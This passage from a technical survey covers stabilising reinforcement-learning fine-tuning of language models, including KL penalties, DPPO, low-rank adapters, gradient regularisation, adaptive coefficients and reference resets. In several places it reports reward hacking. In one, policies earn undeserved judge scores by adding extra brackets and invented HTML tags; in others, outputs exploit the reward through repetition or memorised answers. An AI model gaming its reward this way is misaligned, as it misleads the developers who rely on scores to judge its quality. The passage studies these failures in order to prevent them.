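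Under GRPO with clipping, training failed with both recomputed and recorded probabilities, while VeXact kept the small model's training reward at about 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero by about step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4. In the recomputed run, the KL divergence between successive policies stayed close to normal for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so monitoring it would have given little warning.

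### Masking mismatched tokens

One remedy is to ignore tokens on which the engines disagree too much. GLM-5 uses a method called IcePop, which computes

$$m_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

for each token and sets the token's contribution to zero unless *m<sub>t</sub>* lies between 0.5 and 2. Within that range, it multiplies the token's contribution by *m<sub>t</sub>*, which also corrects the weight in the example above. Clipping still limits the change from the old policy to the new one, but both of those probabilities come from the training software, so clipping cannot detect the mismatch itself.

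The original version of IcePop included a KL penalty, which the GLM-5 team removed to speed up improvement. The team trained on mathematics, science, programming and reasoning with tools, using 32 responses per prompt, and reported stable and significant gains in all four areas. Those gains come from the whole training setup, so they do not show how much the masking contributed.

Masking could not have stabilized every run. GLM-5 has a component that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each token to draw on. When this selection was not deterministic, performance dropped drastically within a few steps and entropy fell sharply. Switching to a slower, deterministic version fixed the problem by removing its cause. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a similar fix for mixture-of-experts models, in which the training software reuses the inference engine's router choices.

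The evidence on correcting the weights is mixed. In the VeXact experiments, the best remedy multiplied each token by a capped version of *m<sub>t</sub>* and discarded whole responses with too much accumulated mismatch. This came close to the mismatch-free run. But Qi and colleagues found that capping the weights made training collapse sooner. They suspect the cap mostly affects rare tokens, whose ratios vary most, and so weakens their signal. Their runs did not discard whole responses, which may explain the difference.

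*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that training with masking can still collapse if it runs long enough. It finds that the mismatch grows as training moves the parameters, and that smaller updates suppress it. So the rounding error is partly a product of the optimisation, and a lower learning rate may address the cause, while a mask only excludes the tokens with the largest mismatch.

### Limiting the probability that moves

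Qi and colleagues trace many of these problems to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping applies, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the total probability, but the ratio is 0.81, so clipping with a range of 0.2 allows it.

Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), replaces the ratio with an estimate of how much the whole next-token distribution has changed. The measure they start from is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all token probabilities. Calculating it over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO treats every token except the sampled one as a single alternative. Total variation then reduces to

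$$D_t = \big|\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big|$$

DPPO ignores a token when *D<sub>t</sub>* exceeds a limit δ and the update would push the token's probability further away. It always applies updates that bring the probability back. The table compares the range in which a token's probability can move freely under clipping and under DPPO with δ = 0.1.

| Old probability | Clipping with a range of 0.2 | DPPO with δ = 0.1 |
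|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.80 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.89 to 1 |

Under DPPO, the probabilities of rare tokens can change far more than under clipping, while those of common tokens cannot fall as far. If δ were 0.2, a token at 0.9 could fall to 0.70, slightly lower than clipping allows, and the main difference would be how much rare tokens can change. Neither method stops a token at 0.9 from rising to 1, so DPPO does not directly prevent the policy from narrowing.

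To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. A stable method should eventually solve all of them. Two methods that didn't limit the update collapsed as the mismatch between the engines grew, even at very low learning rates. DPPO kept the mismatch small and earned nearly perfect rewards. It became unstable when the researchers measured *D<sub>t</sub>* from recomputed probabilities instead of the ones the inference engine had recorded.

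Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest intervention that would stabilise an unlimited run. Ignoring tokens whose probability had fallen by 0.5 or more in poorly rewarded responses was enough, while a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The harmful updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. They suggest that heavily penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability can damage the model's knowledge, though the experiment provides stronger evidence of which updates are harmful than of why they are.

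In larger tests, models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters trained on about 13,000 problems, and their scores were averaged over 32 attempts at each AIME question from 2024 and 2025. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and finished with better scores. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, it also beat competing methods that reused the inference engine's router choices, even though DPPO did not reuse them. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens worked no better than the simple two-way version.

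DPPO also earned higher scores than GRPO from a reward model, but higher scores can be a sign of over-optimisation. AlpacaEval 2.0 provides better evidence because a separate judge compares the responses. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with DPPO won 80.9% of those comparisons after a correction for length.

A mask can stop a token from moving further from its old probability, but it cannot bring the token back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mask with a weight that falls smoothly. When an update would push a token further away, the method multiplies its gradient by 1 − *D<sub>t</sub>*/δ, where *D<sub>t</sub>* is how far the token has already moved. With δ = 0.1, a token that has moved by 0.05 gets half its usual gradient, and one that has moved by 0.15 gets half its usual gradient in the opposite direction. The paper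 reports more stable and efficient training across several model sizes and numerical formats. In its tests, ordinary KL penalties on each update could do worse, because their gradients again depend on the ratio.

### Low-rank adapters

A developer can also restrict which changes to the parameters are possible. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix *W* and learns a correction *BA*, where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows. With a rank *r* of 16, LoRA learns about 66,000 numbers for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix instead of 4.2 million.

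Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, asked whether this restriction could replace the KL penalty. For a network with one layer, they derive the approximate bound

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \mu e^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A\| + \|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B\|\big)$$

where *k* is the number of inputs to the layer, *A*<sub>0</sub> and *B*<sub>0</sub> are the starting matrices, and Δ*A* and Δ*B* are their changes during training. A lower rank gives a lower bound if the changes are otherwise equally large. But the changes can grow with every step, and the paper's limit on their size grows faster than in proportion to the number of steps. The analysis also assumes plain gradient descent on a yes-or-no classification task. Rottman and colleagues offer it as intuition about LoRA, with no guarantee for a full language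 model.

They trained three models with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using ranks from 4 to 128. Each run lasted 300 steps and used one random seed, with either no penalty or a penalty of β = 0.05. Divergence from the starting model rose with rank, and was about ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks of 16 and below. Averaged over ranks, removing the penalty changed GSM8K accuracy by −0.04, +1.49 and +0.20 percentage points for the three models. It also shortened the runs by an average of 7 to 20 minutes, or roughly 5% to 11%.

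The starkest result came from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose reward fell to zero when Rottman and colleagues trained all its parameters without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the reward ended at 3.0. With a rank-16 adapter, it ended just below 4.0 whether or not the penalty was used. This suggests that the adapter did more than the penalty to stabilise the run. However, the study used a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, five times the figure that Qi and colleagues call common for RL on language models. At a lower rate, full training might have stayed stable without a penalty. Three hundred steps are also too few to tell whether the adapter prevents collapse or only delays it.

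### Steering towards regions where the reward is accurate

Gradient regularisation limits neither the ratio nor the rank. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract a penalty for steepness from the average reward *J*:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

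The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward. If small changes to the response also barely affect the reward, the policy is unlikely to be exploiting a narrow peak in the reward model. Such a peak is probably an error if true quality changes gradually between similar responses. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of one odd piece of formatting. A slightly different response would lose those marks, so the maximum is sharp.

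Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument. Let *P* be the probability that two sampled responses are within a distance *d* of each other but differ in measured reward by more than *K*. If true reward can change by at most *L* per unit of distance, and *K* is greater than *Ld*, the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(Ld)\big)^2 P$$

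For *K* = 2, *Ld* = 0.5 and *P* = 10%, this is only 0.013, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. The link between flat maxima and a low *P* also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text does not have. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

The algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients indicates how to reduce the steepness. In one setup this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by about 1%.

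Ackermann and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models to compare the method against a KL penalty and against no constraint. On AlpacaFarm, which tests general instruction following, a reward model scored responses during training, and GPT-4.1-Nano judged the final win rate against reference responses. On GSM8K, the training reward came from either a rule that checked the answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model, and the final measure was accuracy on test questions.

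| Task and size of the policy | No constraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with a rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with a rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

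The KL penalty lowered the smallest model's score by about eight points when a rule checked the answers, but it kept the larger one from failing almost completely when a judge model scored them. Without a constraint, policies learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularisation had the best result in every row of the results table. The researchers tuned the strength of each method on AlpacaFarm, which makes that comparison fairer, though all the models were small.

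Gradient regularisation also helped with a reward that is harder to exploit. On the MATH problem set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% with it and 54.8% without it. In the hardest group of questions, accuracy without regularisation rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy with regularisation reached 16.2%.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that a flat maximum of the reward can still be wrong. For example, a judge that gave every long answer the highest score would create a broad region of high reward, and small changes to a response would not reveal the error. Gradient regularisation could then guide the policy into that region, where the low gradient would make the reward look reliable.

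### How permitted steps add up

None of these methods sets a fixed limit on total drift. Under DPPO with δ = 0.1, a token's probability can rise from near 0 to near 1 in ten batches without exceeding the limit, because each new batch resets the comparison. Held-out accuracy fell in Huang and colleagues' DAPO run even though clipping was in place.

A low rank restricts the directions in which a weight matrix can change but not the distance, so even a rank-1 correction can be arbitrarily large. Gradient regularisation deliberately leaves distance unrestricted, so that the policy can move far from its starting point if the reward stays accurate there. The gradient is zero once a policy earns full reward on every training problem, whether it uses a sound method or has memorised the answers.

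The tests used to evaluate these methods would also miss some of the damage that total drift can cause. A policy passed the stability test for DPPO if it solved every training problem, which it could do by memorising them. The AIME scores are better evidence of general mathematical skill, but they would not reveal other losses, such as in factual knowledge or fluency in another language. Developers who rely on limiting each update therefore need to test for such losses separately, or keep some penalty for distance from an earlier model and choose its strength as training proceeds.

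## Adjusting the strength of the penalty during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same fixed penalty coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the original model, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence in advance and adjusted β during training to reach it.

### Steering towards a target KL

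At each step, their controller compares the measured KL with the target, caps the relative error at 0.2 in either direction, and rescales β:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta \left[\, 1 + 0.1 \times \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{K} - 1;\; \pm 0.2\right) \right]$$

where *K* is the target.

With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 9 nats, the relative error is 0.5. The cap reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL stays above 7.2 nats, β keeps rising by 2% a step and doubles in about 35 steps. At 6.3 nats, β rises by only 0.5% a step, and it stops changing when the KL reaches the target.

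The PPO paper had already described a coarser rule, which doubled the coefficient β when the KL exceeded 1.5 times its target and halved it when the KL fell below the target divided by 1.5. Schulman and colleagues measured the KL from π<sub>old</sub>, so each new coefficient applied to a fresh update, and its starting value made little difference. Total drift responds more slowly because a stronger penalty has to reverse changes from many earlier updates, so doubling β at every step could easily overshoot.

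Small steps can also cause problems, because β may keep rising long after the policy has passed the target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive coefficient that started at 0.05. Its reward began to fall midway through training. The paper attributes this to a KL so large that the penalty outweighed the reward. Under the rule above, 100 steps well over the target would raise β from 0.05 to 0.36. At a KL of 20 nats, the penalty would then be about 7 units of reward instead of 1.

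Developers can respond by adjusting β faster. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally used a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.1, which cuts the doubling time to about 18 steps. *Pixelis* (2026), on reasoning about images, uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, so β can start rising before the KL has moved far. The controller targets a KL of 0.15 nats per token, with a range of 0.10 to 0.20. *Pixelis* reports that it settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule, but someone still had to choose the target and the three gains.

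An adaptive coefficient may still need tuning. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used one and searched for a good initial value between 0.2 and 0.4. It discarded runs that ended with a KL above 20, because higher KL values had tended to accompany repetitive text that exploited the reward.

### The coefficient as a Lagrange multiplier

The same idea has a more formal version in constrained optimisation. The developer sets a limit δ on drift and looks for the policy that earns the most reward within it:

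$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \delta$$

The Lagrangian combines the reward and the limit in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \delta\big)$$

For a given β, the term βδ is a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises the ordinary penalised objective. The multiplier β then adjusts until the policy meets the limit:

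$$\beta_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \beta_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{KL}_t - \delta)\big)$$

where η is a step size. The rule of Ziegler and colleagues does much the same thing by multiplication. *ARES* (2025), which trains models to adapt how long they reason, proves that the best policy uses the whole limit unless β has fallen to zero. The proof relies on the reward being linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL limit being convex. It applies to all possible distributions, whereas a network can represent only some of them, so it is a guide to training rather than a guarantee.

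*ARES* calls δ a thinking budget because a limit on KL also limits how much the average length of the reasoning can change. If responses have at most 10,000 tokens, a limit of 0.02 nats keeps the average within 1,000 tokens of the reference model's.

At the optimum, β equals the rate at which the maximum expected reward rises with the KL limit δ, so choosing a KL target indirectly sets β. If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest possible gain in expected reward is √(2δ), which gives β = 1/√(2δ). A limit of 2 nats therefore corresponds to β = 0.5, and a limit of 8 nats to β = 0.25.

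Sometimes the KL limit is higher than the task requires. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, a policy can solve it every time at a KL of 2.3 nats. With a limit of 5 nats, the constrained optimum has β = 0. A controller would keep lowering β because the KL is below 5, and the policy could then drift up to 2.7 nats further from the reference model without gaining any reward.

### Limiting the reward instead of the drift

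A developer can also put the limit on the reward. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studies training with several reward models at once, where the developer has to decide how much weight to give each one. Each reward model is useful only up to some score, beyond which over-optimisation sets in. The paper's method makes each weight a Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training to keep that model's score within its useful range.

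One form of the problem asks for the smallest drift that brings every reward to its threshold:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] = \theta_i \;\text{ for each } i$$

The multiplier μ<sub>i</sub> rises while reward *i* is below its threshold θ<sub>i</sub> and falls once the reward exceeds it. Suppose one reward model scores fluency and another scores factual coverage. If the weights are fixed and fluency is easy to improve, training may keep raising the fluency score after it no longer measures fluency. Multipliers lower the weight on fluency once its score exceeds the threshold, so training can concentrate on coverage.

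With a single reward model, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e<sup>μ*r*</sup>, so μ corresponds to 1/β. For normally distributed rewards, requiring a gain of four standard deviations leads to the same optimal policy as a KL limit of 8 nats. The method is therefore more useful when there are several rewards to balance.

The thresholds are hard to find. Moskovitz and colleagues found that they depend strongly on how the reward models correlate, so a threshold measured for one reward model alone may be wrong when others are present. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method with one reward model and found the threshold by running PPO without a KL penalty and plotting the results against a gold model. A developer with a gold model could instead have stopped that run when the gold model's score peaked.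 Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a search that finds the thresholds within a single run, but any such search needs some measure of true quality to compare thresholds.

### SAFE: entropy and the speed of improvement

Some recent controllers respond to signals besides KL. *SAFE* (Maity, 2026) begins with a failure in one of Maity's own PPO variants. The estimated KL per token was −0.09 at step 1,400, and a standard adaptive controller loosens the constraint when the estimate is negative. By step 1,550 the estimate had reached 2.89 and the reward had fallen from 0.71 to 0.41.

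True KL is never negative, though an estimate from a small sample can be. SAFE responds by charging nothing until a smoothed KL estimate exceeds a threshold τ. Above the threshold, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,(\mathrm{KL} - \tau)^2 \times \max\!\left(0.5,\; \frac{2}{H + 0.1}\right)$$

where *H* is the policy's entropy and λ is a fixed coefficient. At the same excess KL, the penalty is more than three times as strong at an entropy of 1 as at an entropy of 4, because Maity regards low entropy combined with high KL as a sign of exploitation.

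The predictive part is a PID controller that moves τ between 0.1 and 0.6 according to how fast the reward is rising. Improvement of more than 0.001 per step loosens the limit, and slower improvement tightens it. SAFE also uses two value functions and gives more weight to the lower estimate. Maity compared it with PPO and with an intermediate version that had the two value functions and a simpler one-sided KL penalty:

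| | PPO | Intermediate version | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over the run | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| Average reward in the last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.729 |
| Drops in reward of more than 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spikes in the value function's loss | 28 | 1,256 | 435 |

SAFE made training steadier, but its final reward was only 0.003 higher than PPO's. The experiment trained one 3-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps, and Maity acknowledges that he tuned at least eight settings by hand and did not test the components separately. The significance test compares rewards at individual steps, so it does not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

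The KL measurements may also be biased. In the intermediate version, the estimate averaged −0.241 over the whole run, which is hard to explain by sampling noise. One possible cause is that the software sampled tokens with different settings from those it used to compute their probabilities. A controller that relies on a biased estimate will hold the policy at the wrong distance from the reference model, even if the controller is well tuned.

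SAFE uses the speed of improvement to adjust its limit, but the training reward also rises during over-optimisation, so SAFE could loosen the limit just when the policy is exploiting the reward model. The entropy term may counteract this, but Maity did not test SAFE on a reward model with known flaws and presents SAFE's resistance to exploitation as a hypothesis.

### EXPO: the accuracy of the batch

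Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, set the coefficient from the policy's average accuracy on the current batch. They argue that a policy that fails most problems should be free to leave the reference model behind, while one that succeeds has more to lose from drifting. The paper, since renamed *FG-ExPO*, uses the rule

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \beta \cdot \frac{\tanh(a) + 1}{2}$$

where *a* is the fraction of correct responses in the batch. With β = 0.02, the effective coefficient is 0.010 when every response is wrong and about 0.018 when every response is right. All responses in a batch share the same coefficient, whether or not they are correct. The rule never looks at the KL, so it has no target and does not limit total drift.

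Lin and colleagues combined this KL rule with a curriculum that favours problems the policy solves about half the time. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and measured how often at least one of 32 attempts was correct. GRPO averaged 74.04% over six benchmarks, compared with 75.16% with the KL rule alone, 76.29% with the curriculum alone and 76.70% with both. The KL rule added 1.12 points by itself and 0.41 on top of the curriculum.

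Its separate gain came from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 63.33% to 73.33%, or three more problems out of 30. Scores on three of the other five benchmarks fell and two did not change. The comparison also does not show whether accuracy was a useful signal, because the effective coefficient was always lower than the 0.02 in the GRPO baseline. A run with β fixed at about 0.015 would show how much of the gain came from weakening the penalty alone.

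### DualLoop-DPO: a counterpart in preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without sampling new ones or using a separate reward model. For each pair it minimises −log σ(β*M*), where *M* measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response than the reference model does. β affects both how far the policy ends up from the reference model and how large its updates are.

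*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) introduces DualLoop-DPO, which adjusts the penalty strength β in two ways. A fast loop raises β on high-entropy batches to make the policy learn more from pairs it is unsure about. A slow loop raises β when a smoothed KL exceeds a target of 0.04.

The slow loop may not always reduce drift. The strength of a DPO update is proportional to β σ(−β*M*). When *M* is 0, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the update five times stronger. When *M* is 10, the same change makes it about eight times weaker. A larger β therefore weakens updates on pairs the policy has already learned, but strengthens updates on pairs it has barely begun to learn. Chai also warns that a high β causes drift, and his runs lasted only 120 steps.

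Chai trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 300 pairs with one random seed. Two language-model judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to a fixed β in 86.3% of comparisons. DualLoop-DPO also won 77.5% of comparisons with the method from *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which chooses a separate β for each pair by estimating how the policy would behave with a slightly different coefficient. In that comparison, one judge preferred DualLoop-DPO 91% of the time and the other 64%. On a set of safety prompts, DualLoop-DPO beat the fixed-β version but won only 30.5% of comparisons with the untrained model. These results are too limited to show that the controller would help in a full-scale run.

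### What a KL target leaves undecided

A controller can regulate how far the policy drifts, but not whether the changes are good. The policy in the earlier example starts with a 10% chance of using a shortcut that works on training problems but fails on many new ones. A KL target of 0.51 nats lets it use the shortcut half the time, which raises training accuracy from 63% to 75% and lowers accuracy on new problems from 58% to 50%. Under the same target, a sound new method that started at 10% could also reach 50% use.

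The KL target is also a guess, because the KL at which true quality peaks depends on the reward model and its data, and developers usually find that point only by passing it. The right target also depends on response length. A target of 10 nats for the whole response allows about 0.4 nats per token over a 24-token continuation, but only 0.001 over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. If responses grow during training, a target for the whole response becomes stricter per token, while a per-token target allows more total drift.

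### The return to fixed coefficients

Lambert reports that practice has largely gone back to a small fixed β, or to no penalty in many reasoning recipes. The developers of TRL, a widely used training library, removed its adaptive controller when they rewrote the code. Lambert does not say why practice changed. One possible explanation is that the controller was meant to make research runs comparable at the same KL, whereas a developer who wants the best model can compare finished models on held-out tests. A controller also replaces one setting with several, and a changing β makes the penalised reward harder to compare across steps.

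A controller also has little to adjust when the penalty is very weak. Ivison and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their final recipe for terminal agents because, according to Lambert, a co-author, a small penalty lowered the reward, although it made collapses less severe. Developers can still monitor the KL without controlling it. Lambert notes that a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. A controller that holds the KL near its target can hide this warning, and β then rises instead.

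An adaptive coefficient is more useful when the scale of the reward is unknown. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the changes that RL made to a teacher's token probabilities. The size of this signal depends on the teacher's own reward and KL coefficient, which nobody can recover from the teacher's checkpoints. No single coefficient suits every teacher-student pair, so the method adjusts the coefficient during training based on the sign of the reward signal instead of a KL target.

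Even a well-chosen KL target becomes restrictive in a long training run if the reference model never changes. Once the policy's divergence from the reference reaches the target, the policy must undo some of its earlier changes to learn anything that requires more drift.

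## Moving the reference model

A reference reset replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The KL divergence then starts again from zero, and the policy keeps what it has learned without further penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeekMath* when it retrained its reward model. ProRL, the recipe for very long training runs, resets the reference periodically, and *Scaling Up RL* describes the procedure in detail.

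### Resets in a three-week run

For *Scaling Up RL*, researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning. The training set contained about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or about three weeks on 32 GPUs.

The penalty coefficient β was 0.0001, a tenth of the value in DeepSeek-R1. The researchers kept the penalty because even this small amount slowed the fall in entropy. They think the case for removing it applies mostly to base models without supervised fine-tuning.

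They found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, while the policy changed less and less. Their remedy had four steps:

1. Train with the penalty while monitoring KL divergence, entropy, response length and scores on a validation set.
2. When the scores level off or fall, copy a recent version of the policy into the reference model.
3. Clear the optimiser's state, which holds running averages of past gradients.
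4. Resume training, with new data or settings if needed.

The recipe consisted of eight consecutive runs. The first reset is the clearest evidence that the procedure helps. When the researchers extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. After a reset, with the same data and settings, validation scores kept improving. Later resets are harder to interpret because other things changed too. In the sixth and seventh runs, for example, the researchers reset twice but also doubled the number of responses per prompt to 32.

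Even the first reset changed both the reference model and the optimiser. *Scaling Up RL* used an optimiser from the Adam family, which divides each update by the average size of recent gradients. With the usual settings, that average covers about a thousand steps, so a burst of large gradients can keep later updates small for a long time. Resetting the optimiser would fix this without a new reference model, but the paper reports no run that reset only one of the two.

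The penalty's large share of the loss is also only weak evidence that the penalty was holding the policy back. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so the reward part of the loss can be close to zero even when its gradient is large. At β = 0.0001, the penalty's gradient on a token matches that of an advantage of 1 only when the reference model gives the token about 10,000 times the policy's probability. The researchers saw sudden spikes in KL, so such tokens may have mattered, but the researchers did not compare the penalty's gradient with the reward's.

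### Whether long training finds new solutions

The finished model improved on its starting point by an average of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The validation set that guided the resets included parts of the final benchmarks, which may have inflated these gains slightly.

Long runs like this one bear on the dispute that Yue and colleagues opened over whether RL gives a model solutions it lacked or only makes existing ones more frequent. ProRL is leading evidence for the first view, but part of its large improvement on logic puzzles came from learning where to write the answer. The starting model did badly even on simple arithmetic puzzles, largely because it put its answers in the wrong format. On harder puzzles, such as games, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which the researchers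 attribute to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

The benchmarks also counted only single attempts, so, like the tests by Mittal and colleagues, they cannot settle the dispute.

### Why *k* stages equal one stage with a weaker penalty

Suppose each stage of training reaches the exact optimum of its penalised objective before the next reset. The first stage multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales. The second stage starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again. After *k* stages,

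$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)^k \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}$$

As Ackermann and colleagues point out, this is the optimum of a single stage with coefficient β/*k*. For right-or-wrong rewards, each stage adds 1/β to the log odds of a right answer. The table shows the effect for a problem that the original model solves 10% of the time, with β = 1.

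| Stage | Chance of a right answer | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

One stage at β = 0.2 would also give 0.94. By the fifth stage the policy is 1.96 nats from the original model, yet the divergences penalized across the stages add up to only 0.42. When a developer resets the reference, the strength of the constraint therefore depends on both β and the number of stages, and with enough resets the constraint no longer keeps the policy near the original model.

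Errors in the reward build up in the same way, so ten stages at β = 1 magnify them as much as one stage at β = 0.1.

Rare solutions can become common too. If the original model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the ideal policy at β = 1 solves it more than half the time after 14 stages. But resets cannot make a solution more common if the policy never samples it.

The equivalence makes the Nvidia result more puzzling. At β = 0.0001, the optimum of a single stage already gives up almost no reward, so resetting the reference model could hardly improve it. If the resets helped, they must have done so by changing how training moved towards the optimum.

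### Higher true reward at the same proxy reward

Ackermann and colleagues tested this directly by comparing resets with an equally weak fixed penalty. Their policies summarised Reddit posts, and a gold reward model stood in for true quality, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They reset the reference model every 200 gradient steps in the main experiments.

The policy with resets had a coefficient of 0.3 and the one without resets had 0.06, so five stages of training with resets should match training without them. At step 1,200 the two policies had similar proxy rewards, as the equivalence predicts, but the policy with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. For the same 1-billion-parameter model, none of the fixed coefficients tested matched the results with resets.

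They also tried lowering β gradually, using β/*i* in stage *i* while keeping the original reference model, so that each stage had the same ideal optimum as with resets. This did better than a constant β but worse than resets. Their explanation is that a reset holds the policy close to the good region it has just found, whereas a weaker pull towards the original model leaves it free to drift in other directions.

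Measurements during training fit this account. Just after a reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, the maximum became flatter, and the training reward model predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately, so the next stage began where the reward was more reliable. Gradient regularisation is designed to produce this effect directly.

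On this explanation, the timing of the reset matters because the useful part of a stage comes after the reward has stopped rising. Longer stages generally gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL, but 400-step stages required too much computation to use routinely.

The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to reference summaries, with β tuned for each method.

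| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The advantage did not carry over to general instructions. On AlpacaFarm, resets had a win rate of 17.4% with the smallest model, against 16.9% for a fixed penalty, but with the largest model their win rate was lower, at 49.2% against 52.8%. In three repetitions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each with a new reward model, resets did worse twice and better once. Resets also made little consistent difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that because DPO has no separate reward model, there are no narrow peaks in the reward to avoid.

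### How a fixed reference can lose the best response

Huang and colleagues offer a different reason to move the reference, one that applies even when the reward is perfectly accurate. They measure coverage by the expected number of samples needed to obtain a best response:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses} \mid x)}\right]$$

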